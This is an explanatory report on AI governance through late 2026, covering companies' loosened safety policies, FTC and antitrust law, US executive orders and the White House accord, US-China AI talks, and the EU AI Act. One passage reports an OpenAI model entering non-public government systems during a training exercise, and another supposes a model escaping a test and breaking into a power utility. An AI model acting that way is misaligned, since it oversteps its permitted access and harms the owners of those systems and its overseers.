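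That last change matters because other companies had similar clauses. If each company measures its risk against its rivals, one company's lower standard gives the next a reason to lower its own, and none of them has to break a written commitment. The industry's Frontier Model Forum has argued, in defense of such clauses, that a company with fixed thresholds could lose ground to less careful competitors. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice.

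Anthropic made the largest change and explained it at the greatest length. Its policy had stated that the system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, has no such commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

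- The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But the tests were not strong evidence that the risk was high either, and by the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available.
- Governments had moved slowly, and the political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. A RAND report had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

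*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, adds a reason given in the policy itself, that a company that pauses while others continue would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund also point out that the old promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. In the first version of the policy, this exception covered only an "extreme emergency", but Anthropic broadened it in the second.

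These are serious reasons, but they were not all new in 2026. Anthropic writes that when it drew up the policy in 2023, it recognised that the strongest safeguards would probably be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it hoped governments would be coordinating by the time it needed those safeguards. The pause commitment partly relied on that coordination.

The revision was only partly a retreat. Anthropic kept its existing protections and promised to report every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. It also publishes a roadmap of non-binding goals and grades itself on them. In October 2026 it announced in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it had an automated way of finding holes in its biological-weapons safeguards, meeting one of those goals almost three months early.

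Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They came to a cautiously positive view of version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy because they think an honest statement of limits is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

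*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026, less than a year after adopting version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned share sale. It told investors that it had met one of its thresholds, the point at which AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. Anthropic based the finding on the models it expected to have, not on those it had already observed. The old policy would have required it to make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, whereas version 3.0 required it to pursue the relevant goals on its own roadmap.

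On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) sets out the company's voluntary actions and proposes principles for legislation. The pause is narrower than Anthropic's old commitment, which also covered training, and the company can end it whenever it chooses. It is still the clearest case so far of a company holding models back, and it came nine months after Anthropic deleted its promise to do so.

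### When the law reaches a voluntary promise

A company that breaks a voluntary commitment can still be liable for having misled people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. It must show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and likely to affect their choices, but it doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive. California can now also fine the largest developers for violating their own frameworks.

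In the best-known precedent, the FTC accused Facebook in 2011 of breaking its promises about the privacy of users' data, and Facebook settled by accepting an order on its future conduct. In 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion over charges that it had violated that order. Usually, a first deception leads to an order, and the company faces a large penalty only if it disobeys that order.

If an AI company's website says that outside experts test every model before release, and the company then releases one without outside testing, the FTC would have a plausible case, provided it could show that the claim mattered to customers. That may be harder to show for someone paying $20 a month for a chatbot than for a hospital or a bank. If the website had said only that the company "may" invite outside experts, there would be no false statement to sue over. Whatever xAI's motives were, its change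 from "would" to "may" also reduced its legal exposure. A company that openly rewrites its promise, as Anthropic did, similarly reduces its exposure from that day on. Deception law therefore gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, as well as punishing dishonest ones.

Investors who lose money can also sue under US securities law, which prohibits materially false or misleading statements in connection with the sale of shares. They must ordinarily prove that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. If the statement is in the registration documents of a public offering, however, a buyer can usually recover from the company without proving intent. Anthropic's statement about its threshold would therefore expose it to more liability in a prospectus than on a blog. But a company can protect itself by disclosing its failures, because the law requires it to describe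 the risk accurately but not to reduce it. Any damages would go to shareholders, and no court would order a safety test on this ground.

### Why a joint promise can be illegal

Anthropic explained dropping its pause commitment largely by saying that it could not stop while its rivals continued. A joint pause is the obvious remedy, but competition law makes it risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back output or quality is a classic example.

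On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis all publicly agreed the same day. Six days later four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying users. They argue that the companies made an illegal deal that would reduce the value of what subscribers pay for, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

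According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs built their complaint from public statements. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. These remarks suggest that the companies knew of the legal problem and that at least one meant to go ahead anyway. The complaint also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several labs, that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone.

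The plaintiffs object to the "shortcut" of replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint", according to the complaint quoted in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). They do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies lobbying for regulation or for an exemption. On this theory, a pause that one company could lawfully make alone could be unlawful if four companies agreed to it.

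The first weakness of the case is the evidence of an agreement. Since a 2007 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs have needed facts suggesting that competitors actually agreed, beyond showing that they behaved alike. Four executives endorsing an idea on the same day may not be enough. The subscribers must also show harm, which is hard to do in a suit filed six days after the essay.

If plaintiffs can prove an agreement, safety may be a poor defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court considered a case in which a society of engineers had banned its members from competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous structures. The court held that defendants could not justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The AI companies could reply that customers value safe products and that joint safety work improves what they buy. That argument is stronger for a shared testing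 standard than for an agreed limit on the pace of development. Private plaintiffs who win antitrust cases recover three times their losses.

The government has shown little enthusiasm for removing the antitrust risk. The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

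An antitrust exemption for safety cooperation may not be necessary. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors whether the law should treat an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities as ordinary safety cooperation or as conduct needing special protection. One position it offered them was that existing antitrust principles can already recognise genuine, narrowly tailored cooperation. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller leans the same way in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that several existing legal routes leave more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

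## What happened to White House orders and accords after the signing?

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 put a legal duty on AI companies for about a year. President Trump's order of June 2026 and the accord he signed with six companies that September are voluntary, so companies can ignore them without breaking the law. But the government had more power over releases than the June order gave it. Ten days after that order, the Commerce Department used a different law to restrict Anthropic's two newest models, and the company had to take them offline.

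### Biden's order relied on a law from 1950

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law from the Korean War, to place a duty on private companies. Presidents mostly use it to make manufacturers fill government orders first. It also lets the government demand information from companies about industries that matter to national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses can face a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

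Most of the order, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, told agencies to write guidance and reports. The provision on large models gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start collecting information from companies that were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report:

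- their training plans, and how they protected the training process from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or hacking

Companies that acquired very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power. These rules required only reporting, so a company could submit alarming test results and release the model the same day.

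On 29 January 2024, the White House announced that Commerce had used the act to compel reports from developers of the most powerful systems. The lag was about three months, compared with 20 months for South Korea's AI act. Biden could move this fast because Congress had already provided the power and the penalty. It is hard to know how much the duty achieved, because outsiders cannot tell how fully the companies replied. Commerce collected the reports through a survey, which it later described as a pilot, and the act generally keeps such answers confidential.

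On 9 September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, proposed a rule to make the reporting routine. Companies would notify the bureau every quarter if they had trained a model above the threshold or planned to within six months, and would then have 30 days to answer its questions. The bureau expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies. The draft was slightly narrower than the order because it covered only clusters with links between machines faster than 300 gigabits per second, up from 100 in the order.

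The public had until 11 October to comment. Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump, who had campaigned on repealing the order, revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. So the survey was the only reporting duty on developers that ever applied. A separate rule requiring cloud providers to report foreign customers who trained large models also remained only a proposal. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the think tank Center for American Progress, describes duties on AI companies and on cloud companies as the order's two main kinds of regulation.

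Commerce took more than ten of Biden's remaining fifteen months in office to publish its draft rule. A final rule would probably have outlasted his presidency for a while, but Trump could end the instruction behind the survey with a signature.

### Ninety days became thirty

Trump's own order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber added to concern about such models. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* calls the order a notable departure for an administration that had resisted anything it thought might slow AI down.

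The first version of the order would have let companies voluntarily give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release, according to the draft in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026). On 2 June he privately signed a scaled-back order with a 30-day window.

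The official text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up the programme. They had to build a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the companies, which works roughly like this:

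1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure such as banks and utilities can use the model early to strengthen their defences.

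Many accounts, including JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), describe the government's access period of up to 30 days as running until a model's public release. In the signed text, it runs until the release to trusted partners, which may come earlier. If a company planned to give a model to twenty banks as trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could begin on 2 August at the earliest, 60 days before the public release. The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that gave officials access for a single afternoon would also be within that limit.

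The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify. Biden's reporting duty covered both dangers.

The order gives the government no authority to approve or block a release, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. It also bars officials from treating the programme as authority for any mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If officials found during the 30-day review that a model could shut down a power grid, they could ask the developer to wait, but the order would not let them require it. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat who co-chairs the bipartisan AI caucus in Congress, criticised the order for leaving companies free to go ahead with releases.

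### What the government did without the order

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used national-security export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included foreigners living in the United States, and Anthropic responded by shutting the models off for everyone (Kahn, 2026). The ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic in the meantime to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

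OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in the same month. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and shared the list of participants with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration gave OpenAI the go-ahead for a broad launch in early July.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system. It argues that Congress never authorised one and that OpenAI must have noticed what had happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the order would lead to involuntary pre-approval.

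The Center for American Progress also sees a "stark contradiction" between the export controls and the order's ban on licensing, but there may be no legal conflict. The ban limits only how officials may interpret the order's section on frontier models, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so Anthropic could not have sued on the basis of the word "voluntary".

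The critics' account seems largely right about June 2026. Two leading developers restricted their newest models within two weeks, one under a legal order and the other at the government's request. But both cases came before the agencies had finished the framework, and two cases are weak evidence of a system. "Licensing" may even overstate how formal the process was, since a licensing scheme normally has published standards, an application procedure and some right of appeal, and none of these was visible here.

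The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to one person holding this power in secret. It argues that a president could now name one party's national committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other's. It wants Congress to give the executive a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure and court review.

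### The unpublished framework

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official said the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not describe its contents. The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to it, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

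The order did not require publication, and the administration had no plans to publish, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Their account, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), includes these points:

- A covered model is a closed one (the developer does not release its weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risks" clearly.
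- Open models are outside the framework, and nothing in it restricts them after release.
- During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and detailed logs record who uses it.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.
- Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are close to release, not early versions.

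If this account is accurate, the exclusion of open models is the largest gap. A developer can withdraw a closed model, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so a review before release matters most for open models. The exclusion fits the administration's wish to encourage American open models, and a review of American developers would not affect Chinese ones. But a company could avoid the review by publishing its weights.

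The government has good reason to keep part of the programme secret, because a published hacking test would help developers train models to score below the threshold and might show attackers where to look. That reasoning doesn't extend to the definition of a covered model or the procedure for reviewing one. In a letter to Trump on 9 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), 28 organisations accepted that the government might withhold some portions of the framework but asked for its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories ranged from the free-market group Americans for Prosperity to the consumer advocates at Public Citizen. They argued that a framework known only to the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage, and that Congress needs to see it before writing a law.

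The framework was still unpublished the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported the same on 13 October and listed basic points that remained unclear, such as which models the framework covers and who can read it. By then, other groups were proposing fixes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public should not have to take the safety of AI systems on "institutional faith" without evidence that others can verify.

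### The accord on super intelligence

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed with company executives on 29 September, goes further than the June order in that it concerns how the companies run themselves. The six companies that signed are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft signed the White House commitments of 2023 but not the accord.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes the promised controls, internal monitoring, independent audit and board oversight as four layers. Large companies manage their finances in much the same way. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the White House that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

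On the same day, Trump signed a companion executive order that replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across federal agencies (The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026)). The name change places no safety duty on any company. Existing acts of Congress still use the old term, because an executive order cannot amend a statute.

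The accord's later deadline for hiring an auditor is 31 December 2026. A company could meet it by signing a contract, even if the auditor had not yet examined any models. The table applies the five questions to all three White House measures.

| Question | Biden's reporting duty | June 2026 order | September 2026 accord |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must act? | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, and owners of large clusters | Nobody; developers may take part | Six named companies |
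| What must they do? | Report training plans, security and test results | Give the government access to models with strong cyber capabilities | Monitor models, hire an auditor, have the board oversee the results |
| By when? | When Commerce asked (quarterly under the proposed rule) | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Auditor by 31 December 2026; board review by 31 January 2027, as an aim |
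| Who checks? | Commerce Department | Government agencies test the models they receive | An auditor that the company hires |
| What follows a breach? | Fine or prison under the Defense Production Act | Nothing under the order | Nothing under the accord |

Companies under the accord choose and pay their own auditors, as public companies do for financial audits. But US law requires financial audits, professional standards define how to do them, a regulator inspects the auditors of listed companies, and investors can sue over false accounts. The accord creates no legal duty to be audited, and a promise to hire an auditor leaves open which tests the auditor must run, whether the company can limit access to its models, and who sees a bad report.

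Since September, the companies' main visible step under the accord has been to accept the December timetable. In November, the accounting firm EY published *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Duggan, 2026), which advises directors to oversee AI more actively. EY sells audits, so it has an interest in companies taking the accord seriously.

### Cooperation or self-policing?

Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The June order's stated reason is a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation".

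The record of the two administrations gives this case some support. Biden's officials spent more than ten months on a proposed rule that never took effect. Trump's officials finished a framework in 60 days, and the accord had dates 65 days after the signing. Companies may also tell the government more when they don't expect a penalty for it, and officials can revise an informal arrangement as fast as models change. The accord could also be a step towards a law. Free Press Journal notes that it leaves room for federal legislation, and Open Magazine reported in September that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, though it had not done so by early December.

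*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The objection to self-policing is stronger now than in 2023, because xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all since loosened parts of their own safety frameworks. Biden's survey became compulsory within three months, and the slow part was writing a permanent rule, so the speed of the voluntary measures doesn't settle the argument either.

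The government that asked for the companies' signatures can also restrict their models, and did so in June. This gives them a reason to keep their word that is not in the accord's text, and may well make them more careful than an ordinary pledge would. But the pressure depends on what the president wants at the time, and companies have no published standard for judging when they have done enough. The next president could drop the arrangement without repealing a rule.

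## What have the United States and China agreed about AI, and in whose words?

On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts in nearly the same words, so each could quote the other's text back to it. The commitment was political, and neither country can inspect the other's launch procedures. It was also narrow, since a computer could still track incoming missiles, rank targets and advise a president to fire, as long as a person gave the order.

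Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. Their governments have agreed in writing on an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The only source for a much broader agreement, on human involvement in military uses of AI, is what one American official said on television.

### Beijing, May

Trump was in Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days later, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He gave no date or agenda.

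Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thinks Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model that spring changed minds in Beijing. Chinese officials first treated the model's hacking abilities as American hype, but later worried that American firms would build powerful cyber tools and keep them from China, leaving its telecoms and logistics networks exposed. Lee expected this to make China more willing to support a protocol on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication.

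The governments took four months to hold the dialogue, which took place in New York on 20 September, when US Treasury Secretary Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng for trade talks. The Chinese report, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), is mostly about trade despite its headline, and has one sentence on AI at the end.

### Washington, September

Xi's state visit ended on 25 September. The White House published a fact sheet that night, and China published its own account the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI paragraph from each, and the two paragraphs correspond almost sentence for sentence.

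| Point | White House | Chinese government |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its "establishment" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
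| Incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish a channel for "AI incidents" |
| What to call the technology | Both leaders agreed on "super intelligence" | "AI" throughout |

The two accounts overlap closely enough to suggest that officials drafted the paragraph together. Some of the differences may come from translation, but the different names for AI probably don't. The White House reported that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). China's account doesn't mention this, and Xinhua, the state news agency, was still writing "AI" in November. Xi may have agreed only that Trump could use the term he preferred.

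The choice of name could matter later. Trump uses "super intelligence" as a synonym for AI, so for now an SI incident and an AI incident are the same thing. Most researchers reserve the term for systems that far surpass people. If a future American official went back to that meaning, the United States would no longer treat a faulty trading algorithm or an ordinary hacking tool as an incident, but China still would, even if the text of the agreement stayed the same.

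The name also lets outsiders check an American account of what Xi agreed to against a Chinese text, which is rarely possible. There was a similar mismatch earlier that week. On the morning of 24 September, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing next to him, Xi said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control" (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

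### Did the November dialogue take place?

Whether the promised "next exchange" has happened depends on what the phrase means. The Korea Times took it to mean the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen, in which case Trump and Xi kept the promise by discussing AI there on 19 November. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), describes China's statement as scheduling a dialogue specifically on AI. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, neither government had announced a separate date for such a dialogue, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Neither appears to have announced since then that one took place.

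Because the White House used "by" and China used "in", a session of officials in October would have satisfied only the White House wording. A session in December would be too late under both. But neither paragraph defines an exchange, so either government can say that the presidents' conversation was enough.

### Who answers the incident channel?

The public texts don't specify who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert, or what the country that receives one should do. Finance and trade officials negotiated the channel, but that is little indication of who would staff it.

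American descriptions of what would trigger an alert have changed several times. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that, in the New York talks, the US proposed alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. The fact sheet refers to "SI incidents" and sets no threshold. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a channel through which either nation could promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its own models (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary lists neither subject, according to EconoTimes.

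A case from June 2026 shows how much the trigger matters. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government service that reports Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. This was clearly an AI incident, but it's arguable whether it was a "serious" one, and it probably didn't threaten the national security of the United States or China. If the model had entered a server at a Chinese ministry, Beijing would presumably have expected a call the same day.

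The call is meant to keep either government from mistaking an AI accident for an attack. Suppose an American company loses control of a model during a test and it breaks into a Chinese power utility. The utility's engineers, seeing an intruder working from American servers, would naturally conclude that the US government was attacking. A message within the hour, explaining that a company's test went wrong and that the company has shut the model off, could stop China from retaliating. Christopher LaRoche cites the Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as a precedent in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes. But he warns that the US and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other of an incident, so one could still misread a technical failure as an attack.

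Washington also can't report an incident that the company hasn't noticed or disclosed. And a government that had ordered the break-in would send the same reassuring message, so the recipient needs a way to check it. The United States and China have started with alerts, but Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who spoke to the UN Security Council the day before the Washington summit, put the steps in a different order. Roytburg reports that Amodei wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify each other's promises, and only then set up a global alert system.

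The channel may still be a good idea, and governments can set one up quickly when they want to. The June 1963 memorandum creating the Washington–Moscow hotline even specified the cable route, through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, and the line opened about ten weeks later. The AI channel has also been public for about ten weeks, but it has no comparable document.

### Shenzhen, November

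Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) uses the phrase "minimum guardrails" instead. On the same day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This doesn't contradict his agreement with Xi, which is between only two countries.

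China's written account presents AI as a topic Xi raised. In the Russian edition of the official report, Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), Xi says the two countries should coordinate more closely, prevent AI risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The report uses the words "the two sides agreed" for a plan of action on the wider relationship, but not for AI.

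The next day Bessent gave a third version on the American television channel CNBC, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. He said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but later in the same sentence he limited this to "major military actions". Later in the interview he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

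These statements would ask very different things of a commander. The table includes the 2024 sentence for comparison.

| Version | Whose words | What a commander would have to do | What a machine could still do alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments, in writing, 2024 | Leave any nuclear launch decision to a person | Anything non-nuclear |
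| "Joint guardrails" | Trump | Nothing specific | Anything |
| AI always under human control | Xi, in China's written account | Keep the ability to direct or stop every AI system | Make individual decisions under supervision |
| Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Bessent | Have a person take part in every decision, down to rerouting a supply truck | Give advice |
| No autonomy for "major military actions" | Bessent, same sentence | Keep a person in the decisions during a large attack | Fight small engagements, such as shooting down one drone |
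| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Bessent, later | Have a person take part in the launch | Choose targets once the operation has begun |

If a general approved an air campaign on Monday and let software pick the targets until Friday, the general would comply with Bessent's last version of the agreement, because a human took part in the launch, but would violate his first version with each target the software picked. Nobody has defined "major" either, and in a crisis one missile fired at a command post might do more to start a war than a day of shelling.

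Xi's word "control" is arguably stricter than Bessent's "involved". An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour is certainly involved, but has little control with only 18 seconds for each target. Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have argued over the same distinction for years.

Bessent's shifting words may mean very little, since he was speaking in a live television interview, where people are imprecise. A written agreement would show which version was right, but no written statement released after the talks mentioned the military understanding, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how it would work, according to the headline of Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Xi quite plausibly did agree to something of the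 kind, since it fits both his public position and the 2024 statement. But what he agreed to is unknown, and the September mismatches are a reason not to rely on Bessent's account alone.

### Is contact worth having without a text?

Some analysts see value in regular contact between the two governments. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press in September that the emphasis on working-level contact and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) accepts that the Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but argues that the two governments need "a habit of talking" before something goes wrong. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that they could begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical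 information. Officials who already know their counterparts can probably clear up a misunderstanding faster than officials who have a treaty but don't know each other.

In September, both governments put the same two promises in writing. At Shenzhen they came much closer to agreeing on nothing, since the only detailed promise comes from one side and changes from sentence to sentence. After the Beijing summit, analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that it had revealed "how little progress" the two countries had made on AI, among other technologies (CSIS's *Trump-Xi 2026 Summits* (2026)).

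The case for contact also depends on the contact continuing, and the record is poor. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed before Biden left office. An AI channel could also fail the way military contact did in February 2023, when Beijing declined the Pentagon's request for a call between the two defence chiefs after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

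Chan warns that distrust could hold back cooperation, and there is already much distrust between the two countries. The US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. In the interview where he described the military agreement, Bessent called an American lead in AI the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. According to Stan, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

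Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where tariff cuts and the trade truce will leave them less time for AI. The United States, the host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new text would have to come from the two governments alone. It could go in a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, which China's foreign ministry said in September the two sides had agreed to sign. A sentence in the memorandum about human control of military operations, published in both languages, would settle which of Bessent's versions the presidents meant.

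## What changed when Europe wrote its AI promises into law?

The European Union can now fine an AI company for neglecting the safety of its most powerful models, which nobody can do under a summit declaration, the White House accord or the understandings between Trump and Xi. The European Commission, the EU's executive, gained this power on 2 August 2026, nearly 32 months after negotiators announced a deal on the AI Act. The duties on these models took effect on schedule, but the rules for AI in hiring, lending and welfare were delayed until December 2027.

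### From statute to daily duty

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states announced a political agreement on 8 December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Little changed that day because its requirements take effect in stages.

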